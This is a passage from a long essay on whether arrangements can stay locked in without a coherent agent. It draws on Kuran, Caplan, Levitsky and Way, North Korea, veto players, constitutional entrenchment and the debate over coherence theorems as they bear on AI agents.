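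The speed and the surprise fit the model well, but the trigger was a large change in Soviet policy. Soviet troops had crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that they would not do so again, which made protest safer for everyone at once. The model is therefore better at explaining how discontent spread than why the governments fell in that year. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and almost any sudden revolution would fit some set of thresholds.

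Force can also stop a cascade. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party kept power. In the model's terms, the killings raised the risk of joining the opposition above what most people would accept.

The nobles who backed a king's eldest son also disagreed, but openly. Each knew that the others wanted different things and expected them to follow the rule anyway, so learning of the disagreement did not change what they did. A government that depends on preference falsification is weaker in this respect. Its citizens obey partly because they overestimate how many others support it, and they may stop as soon as they learn the real number. Such a government can last for decades and then collapse within weeks, and it is hard to tell from the calm beforehand how close it is to collapse.

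### Do successors soften?

The leaders of an ideological state may lose their faith, as its citizens may, and this too is a problem for the state. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and posted excerpts on Econlib (2005) while preparing it. Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy.

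Caplan thinks succession is the key weakness of totalitarian states. Such a state needs new leaders as ruthless as the old ones, but it also has to compete with freer and richer countries. Future leaders who learn about those countries may lose confidence in their own system, but if the state keeps them ignorant, it falls dangerously behind. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with.

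In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan also argued that the kind of person who rises to the top changes as a regime ages. Revolutions are dangerous, so they attract violent, risk-taking believers. A settled regime offers safe careers, so it attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. On his account, Gorbachev was an opportunist who did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass killing could have saved the system, and he was too squeamish for that.

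80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, reports in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that Caplan puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, and in a later version of the profile put it below 1% using a highly simplified calculation. These figures are little more than educated guesses, since nobody has ever observed a world government.

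### Regimes born of violent revolution

Revolutionary regimes last unusually long, which we would not expect if Caplan is right that the believers die out and the opportunists lose their nerve. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), identifies 20 revolutionary regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900. It defines them as regimes founded by movements from outside the state that seized power by force and then tried to remake society. Of these, 71% survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the other autocracies. The statistical study behind the book, *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, covers autocracies between 1900 and 2015. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and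 the rest 15.

Levitsky and Way attribute the difference to what happens just after the revolution. The new rulers seize property, attack churches or threaten neighbouring countries, which provokes a civil war or an invasion. If they survive, the conflict leaves them with a united ruling group, an army and police force they built themselves, and few organisations that could challenge them. They can then withstand splits among the leaders, military coups and mass protests. Even when Stalin purged 90% of the top Soviet officers in 1937–38, the army did not move against him.

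| After the revolution | Number of regimes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Survived serious threats | 13 | Mexico (85 years), the Soviet Union (74), Albania (47), Yugoslavia (45), Nicaragua (11); China, Vietnam and Cuba passed 60 |
| Lost an early war | 4 | Afghanistan (5 years), Cambodia (4), Hungary and Finland (a few months each) |
| Backed away from radical change | 3 | Algeria (since 1962), Guinea-Bissau (25 years), Bolivia (12) |

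Twenty cases are too few to settle much, and it can be hard to tell a revolution that failed at once from a failed revolt. Levitsky and Way searched for short-lived cases among 219 leaders who had held power for less than a year, and found only Finland and Hungary. Some earlier condition might have caused both the revolution and the regime's long life. But revolutions usually happen where the state is weak or has lost a war, and those conditions normally shorten a regime's life. The difference is smaller when the comparison is limited to regimes with a ruling party, but in any given year a revolutionary regime was still less than half as likely to collapse as one without revolutionary origins.

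Ideology matters in this account mainly at the start. Lenin, Mao and Khomeini took risks that leaders interested only in keeping power would probably have avoided, and those risks led to the wars that strengthened their regimes. Later leaders inherited the police and the party whether or not they shared the founders' beliefs. Even then, a shared ideology was not essential at the founding. Mexico's revolutionaries had none, and their regime lasted the longest of those on the list that have ended.

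Levitsky and Way agree with Caplan that the death of the founders weakens a regime, and think that its leaders' unity fades first, as ambition and rewards gradually replace ideology and fear of enemies. The willingness to shoot crowds also fades. Soviet leaders used large-scale force against protesters much less from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died, and by the late 1980s they found it hard to get soldiers to put down protests. China's revolution came 32 years after Russia's, so veterans of its civil war were still alive in 1989, and they helped unite the party behind the killings around Tiananmen Square.

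The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Caplan measures how long a regime stayed totalitarian, while Levitsky and Way measure how long the same group held power. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death with far less killing. In China, the party kept its monopoly on power but gave up much of the economic system it had fought to create. Mao would have considered that change a defeat for his values, though the regime is classified as surviving in the data.

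Revolutionary origins only partly protected regimes when communism collapsed. Thirteen of the 20 regimes were in power at the start of 1989, and four of those, including the Soviet Union, had fallen by the end of 1991.

### North Korea

North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. It is poor, it has much richer neighbours, and its founder died in 1994, yet it has remained severely repressive through two changes of leader. It also fits awkwardly into the theory of revolutionary regimes. *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (Song and Wright, 2018) points out that the Soviet army drove out the Japanese and then handed power to a collection of Korean factions. The paper also notes that Levitsky and Way counted North Korea as revolutionary in 2013. The later list of 20 does not include it.

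Some of the Korean communists had come from the Soviet Union, some had fought alongside the Chinese communists, and some had fled from the south. They had never had to act together to seize power, so they found it hard to unite against their leader, Kim Il Sung. He played them off against each other and took personal control of the army, then the party. Their divisions seem to have helped him gain this control, whereas in most of the cases Levitsky and Way describe, unity among the leaders made the regime strong.

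Kim Il Sung passed power to his son, Kim Jong Il, who passed it to his own son. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers, speeches and books, describes how the government defended this practice, which orthodox Marxists regarded as feudal. Kim Il Sung traced the Soviet collapse to Nikita Khrushchev, who had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. A son has much less reason to denounce his father, since his claim to rule depends on being his father's heir. The regime had been preparing Kim Jong Il for power since at least the mid-1970s. After 1991, its propagandists presented the family succession as a safeguard against collapse.

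The Kims also tried to keep their people from making the comparison that Caplan thinks undermines such regimes. In 1999, state media blamed the Soviet collapse on governments that had let in Western ideas, and called those ideas more dangerous to a socialist country than atomic bombs. The government stops most citizens from travelling abroad and punishes those who seek outside information. But ignorance cannot explain why Kim Jong Un tightened controls after he succeeded his father, because he reportedly spent several years at school in Switzerland, a rich and free country.

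Inheritance alone did not make succession safe in North Korea. The Kim family still had the old crown-prince problem, and managed it with purges and careful appointments. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens writes in *Why North Korea Survives*, published in Persuasion, that Kim Jong Il reportedly faced an attempted military coup and assassination attempts. Kim Jong Un began assembling a loyal elite several years before he took over, and replaced many of his father's military supporters with party officials.

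North Korea's official ideology, juche, which stresses national self-reliance, changed more than the ruling family did. Officials once promoted juche as a version of Marxism-Leninism that other poor countries could adopt. In 1992 they removed Marxism-Leninism from the constitution, and came to present juche as proof that Korea was exceptional. Kim Jong Il then put the army ahead of the working class as the leading force of the revolution, which contradicted basic Marxist theory. Scholars still disagree about whether juche guides the leaders' decisions or disguises a cruder nationalism.

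Communist leaders say that belief is essential. Xi Jinping told Chinese party officials in 2012 that the Soviet Union fell partly because its "ideals and beliefs had been shaken". Xi had an interest in this explanation, since it justifies tighter control and spares the economic system from blame. Many Western historians put more weight on the economy. Kuran's model suggests Xi could be right in a limited sense. A government can stay in power without sincere supporters as long as people hide their views, but sincere supporters would join an opposition movement only once it was already large, so enough of them would stop it from spreading.

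Outsiders can't tell how many sincere supporters North Korea has. In 1997, during a famine that killed nearly 600,000 people, a panel of CIA experts predicted that the regime would collapse within five years, but it survived. Twenty years earlier, the agency had wrongly expected Iran's monarchy to survive.

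## How can a constitution stay fixed when the people under it disagree?

North Korea's leaders could drop Marxism-Leninism from their constitution in 1992 because nobody outside the leadership had to agree. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so disagreement among Americans helps keep the existing text in place, whether or not many of them like it.

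### Three vetoes on a line

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change an existing rule. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used veto players to compare governments with very different formal structures. In Greece a new law needs only a vote in parliament. In the United States it needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the president.

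Suppose a country makes immigrants wait three years for citizenship, and three veto players must agree to any change. Each player has an ideal waiting time and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A player whose ideal is four years would accept any wait between three and five years, because it would be closer to four than the present three.

| Ideal waiting times | First player accepts | Second player accepts | Third player accepts | All three accept |
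|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 years | 3 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 5 |
| 2, 5 and 8 years | 1 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 13 | only 3 |

The players at 4, 5 and 6 all want a longer wait, so they will agree on something between three and five years. The players at 2, 5 and 8 can't agree on any change, although none of them thinks three years is right. They would be just as stuck with any other waiting time from two to eight years, so whichever rule was in force when they got their vetoes will last. Anyone who inferred their goals from the three-year rule would be wrong about all three players.

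The player at 5 makes no difference, because any change that suits the players at both 2 and 8 also suits everyone between them. Adding a hundred more players with vetoes between 2 and 8 would not make the rule any harder to change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls such players "absorbed". A new player at 1 would matter, because a rule set anywhere from one to eight years would then be stuck.

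Tsebelis found that change becomes harder as veto players grow in number and their views move further apart, though an added player makes no difference if its views fall within the range the existing players already cover. This holds whether policies vary along one dimension or several. In European law, removing vetoes made change easier. Until the Single European Act of 1987, national governments in practice decided unanimously, so each had a veto. The Act let a large majority decide many questions, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

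A veto works only against people who have to use the procedure it covers. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, its majority in parliament passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't block.

### A committee with no utility function

The players who prefer waits of two, five and eight years will keep a three-year or seven-year wait if it is already in place. Their preferences as a group are incomplete, even though each player could rank every possible waiting time.

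No utility function can describe this group. All three players prefer a wait of two years to a wait of one, so two years would need a higher score than one year. But the players at 2 and 8 disagree about whether seven years is better than one, so the group would not swap either wait for the other, and the two would need equal scores. The same players disagree about seven years and two years, so those would need equal scores too. One year and two years would then have the same score, which contradicts the players' shared preference for two.

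Money pumps don't work on the group either. It accepts a change only if every member gains, so no series of trades can lead it back to where it began. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) makes this argument with a committee choosing a pizza, in which one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. It also shows that if the number of options is finite, any preferences without circles, however many gaps they have, match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree.

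Wentworth later decided that he had missed something. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell credit Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with the point that veto players can gain by trading their vetoes. In their example, two people share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. They value the toppings like this:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
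|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose John's concession moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's moves 10 points from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is then as likely as before, pepperoni is 10 points more likely, mushroom is 10 points less likely, and each man's expected value has risen by 0.1. If they keep making such deals until there is nothing left to gain, they will have a single ranking of all the toppings and behave like one agent with a utility function.

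This makes vetoes a less secure way to preserve a rule than the line suggests, and it means a committee that starts without a common goal can acquire one through bargaining. But the contract works only if both men expect the same offers and can bind themselves. Politicians can trade votes on two bills this month, but they find it much harder to promise that their successors will give up a veto in fifty years, so many deals that would unlock an old rule never happen.

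### Where majorities can go

If the three players decided on the waiting time by majority vote, the two who prefer five and eight years would lengthen it to five. It would then stay at five, because two of the three would vote against any further change. On a single question of this kind, a majority settles on the middle view.

This stability usually disappears when there are two questions. Suppose that three members of a legislature vote on the tax rate and the army's share of the budget, both in per cent. Each member prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal. The brackets below show each member's ideal, with the tax rate first, and the other numbers show how far each package is from it.

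| Package | A (10, 10) | B (20, 10) | C (15, 19) | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13 (in force) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| 15, 8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | A and B |
| 6, 13 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | A and C |
| 24, 23 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 | B and C |

Each package beats the one above it by two votes to one. After three votes the legislature has higher taxes and a larger army than any member wants, and all three members are further from their ideal than when they started. They could then vote unanimously to return to the first package and repeat the same series of votes.

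In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that Condorcet's cycle can pass through any package. Unless the members' ideals balance around a central point, which almost never happens, some chain of majority votes leads from any package to any other. Someone who controlled the order of the proposals could therefore get the legislature to adopt any package, as long as the members always voted for the package closer to their own ideal.

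Real legislatures don't wander like this. One reason may be that members look ahead and refuse the first step. Kenneth Shepsle gave another in 1979, structure-induced equilibrium. Legislatures split questions among committees and restrict which amendments members may propose. If the three members have to vote on taxes and the army separately, they choose a tax rate of 15% and an army share of 10%, the middle value on each question. A and C would both prefer a tax rate of 12% and an army share of 13%, but they can't propose the two changes together. The procedure makes the outcome stable, even though the members' preferences haven't changed.

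The political scientist William Riker replied that this only moves the problem to the choice of procedure. A and C have a majority, so they could vote to allow combined proposals. A procedure holds a policy in place only if the procedure is harder to change than the policy. Constitutions are meant to achieve this by preventing an ordinary majority from changing some rules, and a few clauses go further.

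### Clauses that resist amendment

Under Article V of the US Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, so any 13 of the 50 can block it. The 13 least populous states had less than 5% of the population at the 2020 census. Members of Congress have introduced almost 12,000 amendments, and 27 have become law. History News Network's *Jefferson Expected the Constitution to Last 19 Years. Where are We Now?* describes the 1971 amendment that lowered the voting age as the last meaningful change.

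Article V also gave some provisions extra protection. Until 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves, and Congress imposed a ban as soon as that protection ran out. Another protection, which has no end date, gives every state a veto over losing its equal vote in the Senate. The equal vote came from a trade between veto players in 1787, when the small states accepted a House of Representatives based on population in return for equality in the Senate. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, now has as many senators as California, with almost 40 million.

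There are at least three ways round this clause:

- The clause does not mention itself. One amendment could delete it, and a second could then change the Senate. Lawyers disagree about whether the first step would be valid.
- An amendment could leave each state its two senators but move the Senate's powers to another body.
- Americans could replace the whole Constitution without following Article V.

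The first two would still need three-quarters of the states, so the small states could probably stop them. The third has a precedent. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required every state to agree to any change. In 1787 delegates who were supposed to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead, and declared that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it.

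The Germans who wrote the Basic Law of 1949 had seen two-thirds of parliament vote in March 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. Article 79(3) therefore forbids any majority to pass amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. A two-thirds vote in each federal chamber can amend most of the rest.

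Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the provisions it protects either, though most German lawyers think it implicitly forbids its own removal. A government could more easily get around it if the courts read it narrowly. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without court review, over the dissent of three of its eight judges. Under Article 146, the Basic Law also ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, and lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect Article 79(3). Anyone who seized power by force wouldn't need these legal arguments. The clause binds only while judges, officials and soldiers expect each other to obey it, so it is a self-enforcing arrangement like the royal succession.

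### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) listed 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. It counted a constitution as dead if a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own rules for amendment. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

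Published figures for how long constitutions last look contradictory, partly because they measure different things. The 2007 paper gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. It estimates that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19% are still in force at 50. These estimates also include constitutions that have not ended yet. One adopted in 2000, for example, counts as having lasted at least six years, although its final age is unknown.

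*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) puts the predicted life expectancy of a constitution at 19 years. It notes in its conclusion that Thomas Jefferson once proposed exactly this expiry date, so that the dead would not govern the living. The publisher's description of the book has nine years, but this is probably a misprint, because the Cline Center at the University of Illinois has the same text with "nineteen". However, a 2006 draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton gave a median lifespan of eight years and a mean of 14.9. The best short summary is that about half of constitutions last longer than 19 years, the figure also given in University of Texas at Austin's *Government Professor Launches Google Constitutions Website at U.N. General Assembly* (2013).

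How long a constitution lasts is often a poor guide to how long other political arrangements last. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, and its government was authoritarian under nearly all of them. In Chile, by contrast, the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 remained in force, with major amendments, after the country became a democracy.

Old constitutions seem to be safer than young ones, whereas premodern states became more fragile over their first two centuries. The risk that a constitution will end peaks at about age fifteen and then falls, according to a passage from the book that Elkins posted on I-CONnect as *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*. People may grow attached to a constitution, or the weak ones may only fail early and leave the strong ones behind. Very few are old enough to show what happens later. In *Norway's Enduring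 Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) count just 14 out of more than 900 that reached the age of 100. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years.

### What helps a constitution last

Elkins and his colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. In Brazil, the constitution of 1934 would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Like the protesters in Kuran's model, citizens who object to such a move need to expect others to join them before they act. A written constitution can help by giving them a focal point, since it defines in advance what counts as a violation.

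Three features of a constitution seem to lengthen its life:

- **Flexibility** lets a leader or a new social group get a change through amendment or a court ruling, without throwing out the document. The 2007 paper estimates that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend.
- **Inclusion** means that many groups take part in writing and approving the constitution, so more people know what it contains and have a reason to defend it. A public vote to ratify it helped in democracies but not in dictatorships, where such votes are often a formality.
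- **Specificity** means covering many subjects in detail. The researchers had expected long constitutions to be too rigid, but found that they lasted slightly longer. They later suggested that detail makes violations easier to recognise, and that people who have put a lot of work into a bargain are reluctant to abandon it.

The result for flexibility is less impressive than it looks, because it partly follows from how survival is defined. A constitution counts as surviving if the country can make a large change by amendment, but as ended if the country has to break the rules to make the same change. South Korea, for example, has rewritten its entire constitution through amendments. Usually, though, amendments change a constitution much less than replacement does. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, the correlation between a constitution and its predecessor was only 0.53, compared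 with 0.98 between the texts before and after a year of amendments.

The countries being compared also differ in many other ways. In *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, Friedman (2014) tested the same ideas on New Hampshire. Its 1776 constitution was very short, had no amendment procedure and never went to a public vote. It lasted eight years. Town meetings rejected several drafts of a longer replacement before approving the 1784 constitution, which is still in force. This fits the theory, but the first constitution was meant to last only until the war with Britain ended.

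The US Constitution is an exception to this pattern. It is short and hard to amend, and a small group wrote it in private, yet it is the oldest national constitution still in force. In a chapter called *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins and his colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. One exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern, just as her long life doesn't show that smoking is harmless. The Constitution may have lasted partly because American judges have provided flexibility that the amendment process in Article V does not. A review on the history site Bunk argues that Americans live under a largely unwritten constitution, which is much more flexible than the text.

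Vetoes thus make a constitution less flexible. They protect a rule as long as everyone follows the procedure for changing it. But if they block every change for long enough, Tsebelis expects judges or officials to start making the law themselves, or the regime to fall. A constitution may therefore be easier to preserve if it protects fewer rules from change.

Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second oldest still in force. It forbids any amendment that contradicts its principles or alters its "spirit", a clause Ginsburg and Melton describe as a forerunner of the German one. Any other amendment must be submitted to one parliament and, after an election, approved by two-thirds of the next. Norwegians have made 316 amendments this way. In 1814 only officials and men with property could vote, the king ran the government, and Jews could not enter the country. Now every adult citizen can vote,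 parliament decides who governs, and Jews have been free to enter since 1851. The clause protecting the constitution's spirit prevented none of these changes.

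## Does the record show that lock-in needs no coherent agent?

Norway's constitution has lasted more than two hundred years, although Norwegians have amended it 316 times and dropped much of what its authors wanted. Cases like this suggest an argument:

1. The people and bodies that kept these arrangements going did not have coherent preferences.
2. The arrangements lasted for centuries.
3. No coherent agent preserved them.
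4. Therefore, lock-in does not require a coherent agent.

One clear case would be enough to show that lock-in can happen without a coherent agent. But that case would have to satisfy all three premises, and most of the historical cases fail at least one.

### Was anyone steering?

The premise that people lacked coherent goals is easier to defend for groups than for individuals, since each of the kings who reversed a predecessor's religious policy may have been consistent. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the people in charge did not share one stable ranking of outcomes over the life of the arrangement. That is hard to dispute for anything that lasted several generations.

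Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adds two present-day examples. Many company boards decide by majority vote, so a board can choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X even if every director's preferences are consistent. A democracy can form the same cycle over time if three successive governments each hold one of those preferences. Yet many companies and democracies do well despite ruthless competitors and rival states. Bales infers that such inconsistency does them little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. The examples are only suggestive, because they show that these cycles can occur, but not how often they do.

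The premise that no coherent agent did the preserving is the hardest to defend:

| What lasted | How long | Who kept it going | Did they share a steady aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rule of St Benedict | About 1,500 years | Monks whom the abbeys had chosen and trained to keep it | Yes |
| The Latin Church's ban on priests marrying | Nearly 900 years | Popes and councils | Mostly |
| Zhu Xi's commentaries as the examination standard | Nearly 600 years | Families and examiners whose careers depended on them | They didn't need one |
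| Male-only succession in France | More than 450 years | Nobles and heirs who gained from it | Partly, since most kings wanted their own sons to inherit |
| Equal votes for the states in the US Senate | Since 1789 | Small states, which can block any change | Only the small states |

The Benedictine Rule and the marriage ban are poor evidence that lock-in needs no coherent agent, because people who wanted to keep them did much to preserve them. The Chinese examinations are better evidence, because families had reason to teach Zhu Xi's commentaries whatever they thought of them. Every dynasty wanted obedient officials, so the imperial court could be seen as the coherent agent, but that aim didn't require Zhu Xi's commentaries in particular, and the Song government had even banned his teaching.

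Any institution can be described as coherent about whatever it preserved. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Grace (2021) discusses in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that twitches, for example, maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. By that standard, nothing could count as a case of lock-in without coherence.

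Grace replies that coherence depends on what is going on inside as well as on behaviour. Two parked cars, each with a couple in it, can look the same from outside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Only the second couple is likely to drive off, once they settle their differences. The veto players who wanted waits of two, five and eight years for citizenship were like the second couple, and they kept a three-year wait that none of them wanted.

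A disturbance can help distinguish a deadlock from a shared aim. If an accident changed the wait from three years to seven, the veto players would keep it at seven, but an agent that wanted three years would try to change it back. The French succession returned to the old rule after both the treaty of 1420 and the edict of 1714, so by this test France was coherent about the succession. But the men who restored the rule were defending their own claims to the throne, and might have defended a different rule if it had favoured them. The kingdom behaved as if it had an aim, though nobody in it had to hold that aim, much as List and Pettit's courts can reach consistent findings even when a judge is inconsistent.

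These cases support a narrower claim than the one in the argument. An arrangement can last for centuries without any person or committee that ranks outcomes consistently and works to preserve the arrangement, but it may still depend on orderly rules or on many people whose interests happen to align.

### Centuries are not permanence

Strictly defined, lock-in lasts at least about a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an arrangement would need a yearly risk of ending thousands of times lower than a typical state's. Perhaps people with shifting aims can keep an arrangement going for centuries, but only a coherent agent could keep one going for much longer.

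A coherent agent with the founders' aims would probably have kept these arrangements going longer, because each one ended after insiders changed their minds or lost their nerve. The usury ban faded because theologians accepted one exception after another. The Qing court abolished the examinations itself, and the Soviet leaders who followed the founding generation became less willing to shoot protesters.

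Outsiders ended many of the others, including most of the abbeys that closed. An abbot with perfectly consistent preferences could not have stopped the German governments that seized monasteries in 1803. Coherence would have helped in such cases only if it had also made the institutions strong enough to resist.

History can't settle whether coherence becomes necessary over longer periods, because no coherent agent has lasted a million years either.

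### Forms that outlived their purpose

Often nobody had set out to preserve the thing that survived. Rome's official religion and North Korea's official ideology both changed, while the Empire survived and the ruling family stayed in power. The small states of 1787 won equal votes in the Senate to protect themselves, and the same clause now protects Wyoming, which did not exist then. If the founders' aims disappeared while the arrangements survived, we can learn little from these cases about the lock-in of values.

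The general definition of lock-in covers any feature of the world, including features nobody values. A rule nobody likes can still determine who becomes a citizen or who pays taxes, and its lack of supporters doesn't make it less harmful to the people it hurts. So the objection does not support the claim that lock-in in general needs a coherent agent.

The objection is much stronger against a claim about the lock-in of values. The nearest small-scale examples are Benedictine life and clerical celibacy. In both cases the Church chose and trained the people who joined, so people deliberately preserved the values that lasted best.

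Hostility to Jews in some German towns may be an exception, since for the most part no organisation maintained it, but the evidence that it lasted is disputed.

### What the coherence theorems prove

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that incoherent people could keep anything for long. If their preferences leave them open to money pumps, rivals should be able to take what they have. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility has such weaknesses, and later writers on AI safety cited a family of "coherence theorems" in support. Thornley checked these results in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them proves Omohundro's claim.

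- **Theorems about preferences.** John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey worked out which preferences an expected utility function can represent. Their theorems do not mention losses.
- **Results about beliefs.** Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they show only that a person's degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, so none of these results restricts what a person may want.
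- **The complete class theorem.** This comes closest. One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. An agent avoids dominated policies if and only if it maximises expected utility, using probabilities that give every possible circumstance some chance. But the theorem assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

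A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a short theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every swap, and no series of swaps can return it to where it started at a net cost. If it would pay $5 to move from x to y and $5 to move from y to z, it must demand money to move from z back to x. Otherwise someone could take it through all three swaps and collect at least $10.

Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. An agent that can put a price on every swap has no gaps in its preferences, so the theorem assumes completeness too. The two then agreed on most of the substance and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made the mistake. The commenter thought the theorems can't establish a danger from AI by themselves, because someone still has to show that an AI system would have goals.

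Gustafsson defends all four conditions with money-pump arguments, but Bales notes that the one for continuity does not involve a guaranteed loss. It concerns someone who would always pay a penny to avoid a risk of a terrible outcome, however small the risk. Paying may be foolish when the risk is tiny, but it does make the person slightly safer. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does work, at least for predicting how an AI system would behave.

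Wentworth and Lorell gave the best reply to Thornley's positive proposal, arguing that agents with gaps in their preferences will miss available gains. Sami Petersen answers them in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that another available plan beats, and remembers what it has passed up. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed gains, even when it is uncertain about the future.

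An agent's past choices can make its behaviour predictable without filling all the gaps in its preferences, so it need not end up acting like an agent with a utility function. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Petersen also shows that if the mule later meets options it had never considered, there will still be some sets of options it can't rank. An institution that adopted an arrangement by accident and kept it could likewise look, centuries later, as if it had always preferred that arrangement.

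A council that acts only by unanimous consent has gaps in its preferences but no circles, and no trader can exploit it. A majority that keeps reversing itself could lose something on every round. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect trouble for a body that goes in circles, but no reason to expect a deadlocked body to fail.

### Do incoherent agents have reason to reform?

Even without a theorem, agents may face pressure to become more coherent. Grace describes three ways this could happen. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and change them, its makers may prefer a more coherent version, or coherent rivals may outcompete it.

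In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. Next it accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so the user pays $6 a week but can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the assistant also prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

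An institution without coherent goals can waste effort even if no trader exploits it. Grace describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans. It may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next, and make little progress at either.

Rivals can make incoherence more dangerous for an agent. According to *Agency and Coherence*, an incoherent agent falls into traps only by chance when no other agents are around, but coherent agents look for incoherent ones to exploit. Kim Il Sung did something similar when he played North Korea's communist factions off against each other until he controlled the army and the party.

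Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only "non-zero pressure". Bales gives several reasons why an agent might resist it. A weakness does no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it. Coherent agents still fall for fraud and give in to threats, so an agent might do better to learn about finance or build an army than to become coherent. Calculating expected utility over a very detailed description of the world is also too hard for any real agent, although an approximation may be feasible.

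Reform can also look like a loss to the agent that would have to carry it out. Grace leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. In an example from Bales, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it builds a consistent successor, that successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent regards as paying for something worse.

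For a group, the same problem becomes political. If the royal council with circular majorities tried to settle on any policy for good, two of its three ministers would prefer the same alternative. Unless the council can bind itself to a procedure in advance, its incoherence may itself be hard to remove.

Bales ends with the modest prediction that pressure towards coherence will be strongest in situations that an agent meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. The prediction is about AI, but it would fit the dynasties well. Every reign ended in a succession, and a disputed one could bring civil war, so royal families had much more reason to be consistent in how they chose heirs than in how they treated Protestants.

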